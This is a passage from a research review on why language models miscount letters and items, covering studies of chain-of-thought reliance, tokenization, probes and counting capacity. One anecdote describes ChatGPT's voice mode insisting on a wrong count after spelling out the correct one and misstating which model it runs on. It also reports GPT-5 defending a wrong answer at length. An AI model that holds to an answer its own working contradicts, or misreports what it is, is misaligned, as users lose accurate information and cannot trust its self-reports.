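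These puzzles are hard for people too, and even at its highest setting GPT-5.2 failed on almost three quarters of them. In a further test, models could make moves on the board and check it for broken rules. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning off solved 9 of 30 puzzles this way, after solving none of the 30 in a single reply. Working move by move gave it another way to build on earlier results, but it also received feedback on its mistakes, so the steps alone may not explain the gain.

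Some models adjust how much they reason before answering. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes think only briefly and then typically get the answer wrong, and it recommends telling them to think hard. The warning is based on a few users' experience, not a measurement, but it describes the failure that the elicitation thesis predicts.

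Products can also choose between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT began routing each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons. In *blueberry hill*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) describes asking ChatGPT that day how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". It gave the wrong count and defended its answer at length when he objected. The Irish news site The Journal also reported that GPT-5 found three b's in the word, which has two. One of Healy's students tried the same question and got the right answer.

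A routing fault may have contributed to the blueberry error. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the automatic switch had broken for part of launch day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also promised to show more clearly which model was answering. The timing fits, but Healy does not say which model answered him, and nobody has tied the error to the fault.

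Readers suggested that Healy reword his prompt. He replied that a company cannot sell its product as an expert that anyone can talk to in ordinary language and then blame users for asking badly. His complaint is compatible with the view that the failure comes from how the steps are elicited. If the model can count the letters when made to work through them, the product should make it do so without the user's help.

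### The voice that found three e's in "seventeen"

The 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounts the e's in "seventeen" raises the same question about routing, and also the question of whether a model uses the steps it produces. According to Landymore, ChatGPT answered three, and repeated that answer when the video's maker, who posts as Husk, objected that there were four. After spelling out the four e's about five times, it said "Alright" and fell silent. Husk asked whether it now agreed, and it said no, it was still three.

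ChatGPT had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, but it was using GPT-Live-1, the older model that the OpenAI employee later identified. The Journal describes a similar mistake in 2025, when GPT-5 told a user that it was GPT-4o. A chatbot's own statement is therefore poor evidence of which model is answering.

The design of the voice mode helps explain why it did not pass the question to a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), GPT-Live keeps the conversation going and hands questions to another model when they need web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Counting the letters in a short word does not seem to fit any of these categories. Users can also choose an Instant, Medium or High setting. In OpenAI's tests at launch, Instant used a fast background model, and only Medium and High used one that reasons at length. Landymore does not report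 which setting Husk had chosen. When Husk asked the employee why a user's objection had not triggered a handover, the employee conceded that this was a "good point".

Routing explains why a weaker model answered, but not why it miscounted. The control by Wei and colleagues accounts for the first reply, because ChatGPT said "three" before spelling anything, so the spelling could not have influenced that answer. ChatGPT gave the later replies after writing out the letters, so the control does not account for them.

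Two explanations remain plausible. One is that spelling out a word does not involve counting its letters. Numbering each e as it appears keeps a running count in the text, but after a plain spelling the model must do the whole count in the forward pass that produces the number. The other, mentioned earlier, is that the model repeated an answer it had already given. Asking for the spelling first in a new conversation, with and without numbering the e's, would help distinguish between these explanations. A single video cannot distinguish between them or show how often the error occurs.

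### Editing a step to see whether the answer follows

To test whether an answer depends on the written steps, researchers can interrupt a model's solution, replace one step with a wrong one and have the model continue. If the final answer follows from the wrong step, the model was using what it had written. If the model still reaches the correct answer, it must have worked from something else, such as the original question.

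The test needs a task in which every step has exactly one correct result. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) used the task described earlier, tracking four letters through a list of swaps. In that example, the order is B C D A after three swaps and B D C A after all eight. If an experimenter changes the third line to A C D B, a model that builds on the changed line will end with A D C B, while a model that ignores it and goes back to the list of swaps will end with B D C A.

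Xin generated 1,800 problems, 300 each with 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 swaps, and tested 25 open models on them. The prompt included three worked examples showing the exact format, in which each line repeated the swap and gave the full order. This layout was part of the elicitation. In pilot runs with five boxes and no position labels, all the small models got almost every step wrong.

The table shows results, in percent, for the chat-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Random guessing would get the final order right 4.2 percent of the time.

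| Parameters | Direct answer correct, 4 or more swaps | Answer correct with steps, 24 swaps | Follows the edited step | Follows it, counting only problems where its own earlier steps were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.3 | 2.7 | 17.8 | 43.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.0 | 44.7 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| 4 billion | 4.8 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| 8 billion | 5.1 | 69.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 14 billion | 3.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

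The larger models nearly always followed the edit. The rate also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3, from 27 percent at 1 billion parameters to 98 percent at 12 billion, and in Meta's Llama 3, from 7 percent at 1 billion to 73 percent at 8 billion. No model returned to the correct order after an edit in more than 6 percent of cases.

The low rates for small models are hard to interpret, because a model that cannot apply a swap reliably will miss the answer that follows from the edited line even if it reads that line. Xin therefore also counted only the problems where the model's unedited steps had been correct up to the edit (last column). On these problems, the smallest Qwen3 model still followed the edit less than half the time, so part of the difference between models seems to come from how consistently they use their steps.

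Without written steps, no model that could do the task did better than guessing on four or more swaps. The models had evidently not learned the shortcut for four letters. That shortcut needs only a fixed number of layers, so the limit on depth cannot explain their failure. With two swaps, the 14-billion-parameter model answered correctly 58.3 percent of the time without written steps, so larger models were beginning to work through short lists of swaps internally.

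Xin also compared chat versions of Qwen3 with base versions, which are trained only to predict text. At 4 billion parameters and above, both versions followed edits at nearly the same rate when their earlier steps were correct. Later training may teach a model to write steps unasked, but on this task it did not make the model more likely to use them.

Earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues suggested the opposite trend, with larger models often depending less on their steps. Xin's explanation is that those tasks were easy enough for the larger models to solve internally, so they could reach the right answer whatever the steps contained. Larger models also recover better from a false line in a mathematics problem, because they can redo the calculation from the numbers in the question. In the swap task, they would have to work through all the earlier swaps again to recover.

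The results cover one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. They show that when a model cannot do a task in a direct answer, it can do the calculation through its written steps, and one wrong line is then usually enough to make the answer wrong. They do not establish that the much larger reasoning models in current products use their long reasoning in the same way.

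## Letter counting: two studies and what each shows

Two studies from late 2024 tested language models' letter counting on hundreds or thousands of words and reached different conclusions. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, concluded that the models already have the ability to count letters but need to reason before they answer. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, attributed the errors to the complexity of the counting. Xu and Ma mainly changed the prompt, while Fu and colleagues kept one prompt and compared easy words with hard ones.

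### The same words under different prompts

Xu and Ma picked 500 English words at random and asked four kinds of question about each: how often a given letter occurs, whether the word contains a string such as "raw", how many letters it has, and how many different letters it has. They tested GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. GPT-4o counted occurrences of a letter correctly 82.4 percent of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 34.6 percent of the time. The same Llama model solved 78.9 percent of the GSM8K word problems, perhaps because it writes out steps for word problems but usually not for questions about letters.

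These scores are worse than they look. Xu and Ma always asked about a letter that was in the word, and it occurred 1.22 times on average, so the answer to at least 78 percent of the questions must have been "one". A program that always answered "one" would have scored close to GPT-4o and more than twice as high as Llama 3. Llama 3 must often have counted too many, as when it found two a's in "confusable".

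### Three suspected causes

Xu and Ma then tested three popular explanations that would place the fault in a model's design or its original training.

To test whether tokenization causes the errors, Xu and Ma tried to give the models single letters. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, or altered the word so that the tokenizer would split it differently. With the open models, they also entered the unchanged word as single-letter tokens. None of the changes to the text helped every model, and forcing single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lowered it. They concluded that tokenization is not the cause, but later work has put that in doubt.

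Another explanation is that models see too little text at the level of letters during training. Xu and Ma split film reviews and Twitter messages into single characters and asked the models to identify the sentiment. Accuracy fell only slightly and stayed far above guessing. This shows that models can assemble words from letters, but it is weak evidence about counting, because counting requires models to recall the letters in a token, and because a model could judge a review from a few words it recognised.

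Xu and Ma tested a last explanation, drawn from theoretical work by Yehudai and colleagues, which they took to predict more errors in words with many different letters. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 sets of 500 words in which either the length or the number of different letters stayed fixed. Having more different letters did not lower accuracy, but both models got clearly worse once words grew beyond about ten letters. Xu and Ma therefore also found an effect of complexity, even though they argue for the elicitation explanation.

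### Rewording, training and written steps

Xu and Ma next looked for remedies. They wrote four new wordings of each question and had Claude write a fifth, from which they removed any instruction to reason. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four tasks.

| Question | Model | Original wording | Four rewordings | Claude's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter occurrences | GPT-4o | 82.4 | 89.6 to 93.4 | 85.2 |
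| Letter occurrences | Llama 3 | 34.6 | 24.6 to 55.4 | 22.4 |
| Word length | GPT-4o | 92.0 | 92.4 to 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Word length | Llama 3 | 74.6 | 77.8 to 92.6 | 96.8 |
| Different letters | GPT-4o | 89.2 | 78.0 to 95.8 | 52.8 |
| Different letters | Llama 3 | 57.8 | 43.2 to 82.6 | 21.6 |

Xu and Ma concluded that the failures are unrelated to how the question is phrased, because no rewording helped consistently. Their results support the narrower conclusion that wording made a large difference, but which wording would help which model was unpredictable. Every rewording raised GPT-4o's score on letter occurrences, by up to 11 points. The sharpest drop probably occurred because Claude's version of the question about different letters told the model to reply with the number alone, which rules out written steps.

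Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised Llama 3's accuracy on letter occurrences from 34.6 to 70.4 percent, still below the score from always answering "one". The same fine-tuned model got worse at related tasks, falling from 74.6 to 64.4 percent on word length and from 57.8 to 35.0 percent on different letters. Training on word length did not improve accuracy on word length. Xu and Ma also included written reasoning in the training answers, so the model may have learned to write out steps as much as to count.

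Prompts that asked for reasoning worked best. Xu and Ma tried a plain instruction to reason first, a majority vote over five separate solutions, and two methods in which the model revises its answer or compares several lines of thought. Each method raised accuracy on all four tasks, and GPT-4o came close to 100 percent. When Llama 3 wrote out its steps, it spelled out "confusable" and found its single "a". Models specialised in programming did no better than general ones when they answered in words, but when asked to write Python programs, they solved the tasks perfectly.

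For GPT-4o, this is good evidence for the elicitation thesis. Changing the prompt removed nearly all the errors, while the words, tokens and model stayed the same. The original scores probably understate the gap, because Xu and Ma's basic question allowed models to write out steps. Some models did noticeably worse when told to answer directly with the number.

### The same prompt with harder words

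Fu and colleagues tested eight models on 10,000 words drawn at random from a list of the most frequent words on the web. Each model had to count how many times each letter appeared in a word and reply with only the counts, in JSON. A word was marked wrong if the count for any of its letters was wrong. GPT-4o, the best model, got 17 percent of the words wrong, and most models got more than half wrong.

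The researchers then looked for properties of a word that correlated with errors. In the table, 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect positive correlation. "Repeated letters" is the number of letters minus the number of different letters, which is two for "strawberry".

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors across the eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
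| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Models were hardly any better at counting letters in common words than in rare ones. Yank-Jacobs similarly questions the usual explanation of the strawberry error, because "strawberry" is so common that its tokens should be familiar to a model however the tokenizer splits it.

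The scoring accounts for part of the correlation with length, since each additional letter is another chance to get the word wrong. But it cannot explain why errors in counting a single letter also rose steeply when that letter occurred more than once. The models mostly undercounted letters that occurred two or three times. They seldom reported letters that were not in the word, so they seemed to identify its letters correctly but fail at counting them.

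Correlations of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of word length from that of repeated letters, because long words tend to have more repeated letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes how hard it is to avoid this problem when building a test. In its first set of questions, word length hinted at the answer, because only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times. In the set matched for word length, about half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about the letter e, so the choice of letter still hinted at the count.

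In the prompt that Fu and colleagues published, the example of a correct answer leaves out the t in "strawberry". If the models saw the example in that form, it may have encouraged them to leave letters out.

### Why both results can be true

Fu and colleagues' format left no room for a running count, so their results show how direct answers get worse as the counting gets harder, but not whether the same words would remain hard if the model wrote out steps. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o could count almost perfectly with written steps, but mostly on questions where the letter occurred once. Their study leaves open whether written steps work as well on harder counts.

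The format may even have helped with the easier part of the task. GPT-4o got every letter right in 83 percent of Fu and colleagues' words, while it got a single letter right in 82.4 percent of Xu and Ma's. If a word has seven different letters and the errors are independent, getting 83 percent of words right takes about 97 percent accuracy on each letter. The comparison is rough because the two word lists differ, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a model has to write something close to a word's spelling to list its letters in order.

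However, the list does not help with repeated letters. In "strawberry", the model has to write the number of r's right after it lists the first r, before it has written anything about the two in "berry", so it must count all three r's in a single forward pass. This fits the finding that errors were concentrated on letters that occur more than once.

### Is tokenization to blame?

One weakness of Xu and Ma's test of tokenization is that it did not combine separated letters with an instruction to write out steps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with strings of a's and b's, separating the letters helped GPT-4o mini a great deal on the longer strings when it also wrote out steps, but only a little when it didn't. A test without written steps could therefore easily miss the benefit.

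The other weakness is that single-letter tokens are unfamiliar to a model that has learned from ordinary tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect. When Llama 3.1 8B read the questions of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, as single-letter tokens instead of ordinary ones, its score fell from 68.2 to 44.2 percent. On a set of 1,001 letter-counting questions, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent, so seeing the letters helped more than the unfamiliar input hurt. Xu and Ma split only the word in question, which should do less harm, but the benefit and the harm may still have cancelled out in their test, so the lack of improvement doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause.

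Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, raise a similar objection to adding dashes or spaces to words, which lengthens the input and makes it unlike the training text. They left the words unchanged and examined how errors varied across 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Models had to reply with only a number. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.45 percent of the time. Across seven models, accuracy fell as the letter occurred more often (an average correlation of −0.31) and as the word got longer (−0.21), but it hardly changed with the number of tokens (−0.05).

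Fu and colleagues similarly found about the same error rate for letters that occur twice in one token as for letters that occur once in each of two tokens, and concluded that tokenization is not the main problem. Both results show that how the tokenizer divides a word matters little. Neither can show how much the lack of direct access to letters affects accuracy, because the model receives tokens rather than letters whether a word consists of one token or two.

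*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, between inputs of the same length whose letters are more or less visible to the model. It asked models to count the characters in English words and in random strings of the same lengths. A token covered 3.2 characters on average in the English words and only 1.9 in the random strings. With four examples in the prompt and reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B was right on 79 percent of the words and 97 percent of the random strings. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 91.5 and 100 percent. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, did better on English words, but most of the models did better on random strings. The shorter tokens are the likely reason, since one would expect unfamiliar strings to be harder.

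Tokenization matters more when a task depends on a letter's position. When Uzan and Pinter asked GPT-4o for the position of a letter's first occurrence, it was right 64.65 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

The evidence suggests that tokens make letters harder to recover and so contribute to counting errors. But they don't make counting impossible, since GPT-4o reached almost 100 percent accuracy on the same tokens with written steps.

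### Teaching GPT-4o to count in a direct answer

Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,790 words, each paired with its number of r's but no working. This removed nearly all of the model's errors on another 7,790 words, so a model may not need written steps for a task of this size. Fine-tuning did not change the number of layers, which confirms that the limit on depth did not cause the errors it removed.

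The researchers suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. To see whether it had learned anything more general, they tested it on other letters and trained two more versions, one on a's and one on m's. The table shows the percentage of words each version got wrong.

| Version of GPT-4o | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
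| Trained on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Memorising the r's in each token would not have made the model so much better at counting m's, so some of the gain must come from a more general skill, or from knowledge of spelling that the model already had and learned to use. Yet training on r or m did not improve its counting of a's, whereas a person who learns to count one letter can count them all. The researchers do not explain why the training did not carry over to a's.

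This result complicates both explanations. Direct answers get worse as words get harder, but training can make them accurate, so the difficulty depends on both the word and what the model has learned. A correct direct answer from a newer model may therefore reflect training on letter counting, especially if the word is "strawberry", which became famous as a test.

### Current models with reasoning on and off

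The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents shop online, has more recent figures. Before the main experiment, the researchers used letter counting to check that the reasoning setting made a difference. They asked each of six models five questions, repeating each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning set to high. One question was about the r's in "raspberry", one about a letter that "raspberry" does not contain, and three about invented words such as "waspbewwy", whose letter counts a model could not have memorised.

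Overall accuracy rose from 80.3 to 99.3 percent. The table's last column shows how often a model spelled out the word in its visible answer even with reasoning off.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off (%) | Correct, reasoning on (%) | Spelled out the word, reasoning off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 100 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 | 96.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 100 | 96.0 |
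| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0 | 100 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Claude models counted correctly without the reasoning setting because they worked through the letters in their answers. The OpenAI models usually replied with one short sentence and needed hidden reasoning to get the count right. GPT-5.4-mini counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly in 5 of 100 attempts with reasoning off and in all attempts with it on. Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't stop every company's models from working step by step, and someone who compares models without looking at their visible answers could mistake a habit of spelling words out for a better ability to count in one pass.

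The elicitation thesis predicts these results, and the gain took little text. GPT-5.4-mini typically used about 65 reasoning tokens. But there were only five questions, and asking each one 100 times does not test any new words. The invented words also show that difficulty does not depend only on how many times the letter occurs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 counted the five b's in "baspbebbby" correctly in 90 of 100 attempts but never counted the three w's in "waspbewwy" correctly.

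Even with reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" in 19 of 100 attempts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that some much smaller open models, including small versions of Llama 3.2, scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

### Longer words and whole documents

Larni and colleagues varied the difficulty of the word and the reasoning setting in the same experiment. The task was to count all the characters in a word, not the occurrences of one letter. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent on English words that consist of a single token to 46.2 percent on words of six or more tokens. With reasoning on, accuracy fell from 100 to 75 percent. Reasoning made the decline much smaller but did not remove it. Words with more tokens are also longer, so these figures do not show whether the number of tokens or the number of letters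 caused the decline.

The remaining decline may not reflect a limit of reasoning, because the figures include a model, Gemma 4, that probably did not reason even with reasoning switched on. The researchers recorded no reasoning tokens for it in that setting, and with four examples in the prompt, it scored the same on this task with reasoning on or off. Without examples, it scored 87.8 percent in the reasoning condition for words and random strings together, while the other four models scored between 96.2 and 99.2 percent.

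Reasoning also did not help with every task that involves letters. When Qwen3.6-27B had to identify palindromes, reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent with no examples in the prompt, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 percent with four examples. The additional mistakes with four examples came from rejecting strings that were palindromes.

In the hardest task, the model received a document of 200 to 500 words and had to copy out the text between two character positions, such as the 900th and the 950th. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 6.75 percent of cases, and the others were at or near zero. Larni and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested can keep count of positions over such a distance. But DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote only 381 reasoning tokens on average, for documents that averaged more than 2,000 characters. That is too few to number each character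 up to a position far into the text, so its failure does not show how well it would do if it did so.

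## Counts that the model holds but does not report

When a model gives a wrong count in a direct answer, it may never have computed the right one, or it may have computed it and lost it before the output. The second case seems to support the elicitation thesis, since the model can apparently count and only needs help reporting the result.

Researchers look for hidden counts with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers run the model on many words with known letter counts, record the activations at one layer and train the probe to predict the counts from them. If the probe also predicts the counts for new words, the activations contain information about the count, but the probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

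In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, such as one asking how many a's are in "apple" and one asking how many are in "ada". They then copy the activations at one place in the network from one run into the other. If the answer changes, it depends on what the network computes at that place.

### Letters in a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies both methods to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 10,000 questions, split equally among letters that occurred once, twice and three times, and had to produce the number in a single forward pass. Their accuracy was close to chance, and they hardly seemed to be counting. The basic Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers.

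The probes did far better, reading the correct count at the last token of the word more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, on words they had not been trained on. They succeeded even when the model then answered incorrectly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy exceeded 90 percent for individual tokens in the early layers but stayed below 80 percent at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The model therefore loses some of the information between the word and the answer.

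The last layers then push the model away from the correct answer. The researchers measured this by converting the model's intermediate results into probabilities for the next token, as if the model ended at that point. In Qwen2.5-3B, the small network in the next-to-last layer lowered the correct answer's probability by about 4 percentage points relative to the answer the model gave. The final layer's attention lowered it by another 9 points, and that layer's small network by another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly the whole effect, about 7.5 points, came from the small network in the final layer. Larger versions and chat-trained versions showed the same pattern.

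These figures come only from questions that the models got wrong, so the right answer had to lose out to a wrong one at some point. The figures show where this happened, but they do not establish that the model would have counted correctly otherwise. Activation patching did not find any single attention component that carried the count from the word to the answer. The information seems to be weak and spread across components, which may be why so little of it reaches the answer.

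### Words in a list

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models the word "apple" ten times in a row and asked how many there were. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Each word was a single token, so the tokenizer had not merged any of the items. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three failing models.

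Venkatesh traced the wrong answer of 8 in Llama 3.2 1B to the small network in layer 14 of 16. The leading candidate for the answer was 12 before this network and 8 after it. When Venkatesh switched this network off, the wrong answer changed. A probe could read the right number at almost every layer, which Venkatesh takes as proof that the model represents the count correctly and then overwrites it. However, the 12 that was replaced in layer 14 was also wrong.

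Another weakness of the probe result is that the probes may have picked up the length of the prompt rather than the count. Venkatesh trained each probe on only 13 prompts, which differed only in how often the word occurred, so a longer prompt always meant a higher count. A mistake by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the larger versions, supports this possibility. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth "apple" with "banana" and asked for the number of apples, the model still answered 10.

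Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested larger models on lists of different words. Seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters received the same 1,300 prompts, each with a list of 3 to 15 items, and they failed in distinct ways:

- Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B often gave an even number for a list of odd length. In one comparison, the Qwen model was right on all lists of ten items and on only 5 percent of lists of eleven.
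- OLMo 2 32B's wrong answers clustered on a few middling numbers.
- Llama 3.1 70B counted too few items in 99 percent of its wrong answers on lists of common words.

A version of Qwen 32B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text still made the odd-to-even error, and it scored 45 percent on lists of common words, compared with 70 percent for the ordinary version. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the longest lists of strings took about four times as many tokens, so having more tokens to process cannot explain these errors.

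On the lists that a model got wrong, probes recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the model's wrong answer succeeded 40 to 76 percent of the time, so the true count was easier to read from the activations than the number the model was about to give. But the probes worked only within the range of lengths they were trained on.

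Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by scaling and reversing the output of the small network in a late layer. This fixed 20 to 25 percent of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only about 5 percent in Gemma, even though Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. When applied to all of Qwen 32B's answers, the change corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. If the model had a finished count and only one faulty component kept it from reporting that count, the repair should not have spoiled more answers than it corrected.

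### What a readable count proves

A readable count shows that the activations differ in a regular way between, for example, lists of eleven and lists of twelve. Researchers use the correct answers to train the probe to turn that difference into a number. The model does not have those answers when it responds, and its later layers may not be able to make the same distinction. Large counts may be especially hard to use. Bai and Mehrotra found in *Count Me If You Can* that, in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the activations for neighbouring large counts lay three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. The count remained readable, but a small disturbance could turn one number into the next.

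One can test whether a model uses the count in its activations by changing that count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. The researchers could predict the running count well from the activations at the end of each record. But when they shifted the activations at the last record towards a higher or lower count, the model's answer did not reliably change to match. They tried this on only ten prompts for each of two models, so the result is at most suggestive evidence that the models don't use this count.

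Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that a model represents the count internally and fails only to turn it into a digit. Retraining the part of the output stage that produces digits raised accuracy to between 60.7 and 100 percent on four tasks when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy stayed at zero when it could write freely. Retraining attention instead raised accuracy on free answers to 83.1 percent, so turning the count into a digit cannot be the only step that was failing.

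Probing results would be good evidence for a hidden ability if written steps merely helped the model report a count it already had. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested whether written steps do this or produce a new count. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. With reasoning off, the models did about as well as an uninformed guess and relied mostly on the last few letters. With reasoning on, every letter had about the same influence on the answer, as it should. In the reasoning text that the researchers examined, the models went back to the letters and counted them again, which suggests that the steps produced the count instead of revealing an existing one.

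The probing studies help explain how a direct answer can be wrong even though the network contains the relevant information. The information may be too weak or too blurred when it reaches the output, so that the model gives a habitual answer such as "1" instead. This does not establish the ability that the elicitation thesis requires, because a probe that detects "three" inside a model does not show that any prompt can make the model answer "three". For counting the letters in a word, written steps do provide evidence of that ability, since they improve the model's answers. On another counting task, however, they usually make little difference.

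### Counting identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were, telling them to reply with a single number. They started with one letter and added one at a time. Only exact answers counted as correct.

From these results they calculated a model's *counting capacity*, the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. This is the length τ that best divides the results into two parts, where the share of exact answers must be above one half up to τ (p₁) and below one half beyond it (p₂). They did not use the first mistake as the limit because it was usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave exact answers at some length beyond its first mistake.

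The study covered 205 models, many of them with reasoning both on and off. In every test that reached a clear result, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test allowed for up to 3,000. Median capacity rose only from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the amount of text that models can accept grew about eightyfold. GPT-4o's capacity was 50 and Claude Fable 5's was 317.

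Accuracy stayed high up to the limit, then typically collapsed within about another tenth of that length. Many wrong answers were round numbers or exactly 100 too low. The limit also depended on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), which again suggests that models do not use a counter that works on any item.

Dai and Fan compared each model with reasoning on and off in the 77 models where they could verify that the off setting worked. The median change in capacity from turning reasoning on was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning as without. The table shows how much the results varied.

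| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |

Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. DeepSeek's gain is real, and several other DeepSeek models that lost count after 10 to 15 items in direct answers reached 70 or more with reasoning. The elicitation thesis partly holds for these models, since reasoning took them from far below the typical capacity to somewhat above it, but they still lost count on long enough rows.

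A cap on reply length could have hidden larger gains. In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning version used up its 8,192 tokens before the researchers could find its counting limit. They repeated these tests with four times as many tokens, which moved the median change across all pairs from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 models still ran out of tokens or reached the end of the test without a clear limit, so their counting limits may be higher than measured.

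As in the letter-counting tests, some models wrote out steps even with reasoning turned off. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in 400 of 460 replies, although its reasoning was off and it was told to give only a number. This can't account for the overall result, because the large difference in tokens shows that most models answered briefly when reasoning was off.

Dai and Fan then looked for the count inside six open models. Within a model's capacity, a probe on an early layer gave the exact number 69 to 96 percent of the time. Beyond that capacity, the early-layer reading still rose with the number of items, but mostly less than half as fast, and no part of the network they examined gave the exact count. In the last layer, the reading fell as the row got longer. Beyond its capacity, a model therefore seems to keep only a rough estimate of the number of items,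 not an exact count that better prompting could bring out.

### Why written steps may not help

Written steps work like notes, and Dai and Fan argue that a note is useful only if the model can tell which place in the input it belongs to. Suppose a model is counting a row of 120 a's and writes "30 so far". To continue, it has to find the 31st a, which looks exactly like the 30th and the 32nd. The note records the count but not where to resume. A person could cross off each letter with a pencil, but a model can only add text after its input.

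The condition is that the model can put the state into words and tie those words to a place in the input. The letters of a word meet this condition. A model can spell "strawberry" and write a number beside each r, and the spelling determines which letter comes next and where the word ends. Although the two r's in "berry" are identical, the model can use the spelling to count both.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model that writes out its steps can count perfectly under ideal assumptions, by going through the input token by token and updating a total. One assumption is that the model always finds the next token, which is hard in a row of identical items. It may still be possible, because the network also receives information about the order of tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation holds only if this information is too imprecise to single out one item among dozens.

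Dai and Fan tested whether the models cannot carry out long procedures by giving three of them tasks in which every intermediate result has a name. One was a pointer chain, a shuffled list of links such as "river points to stone" and "stone points to lamp". The model had to follow the links and report the number attached to the last word. A note containing only "lamp" is enough to find the next link, because only one line starts with that word.

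Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of about 300 links, more than three times its counting capacity of 89. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, followed chains up to the test's maximum of 320 links. Gemini 3.7 Flash could count 352 items, so the test was too short to show whether it could also follow chains longer than its counting capacity. On a different task, keeping a running total through a list of changes, Gemini failed after 276 changes, fewer than the 352 items it could count.

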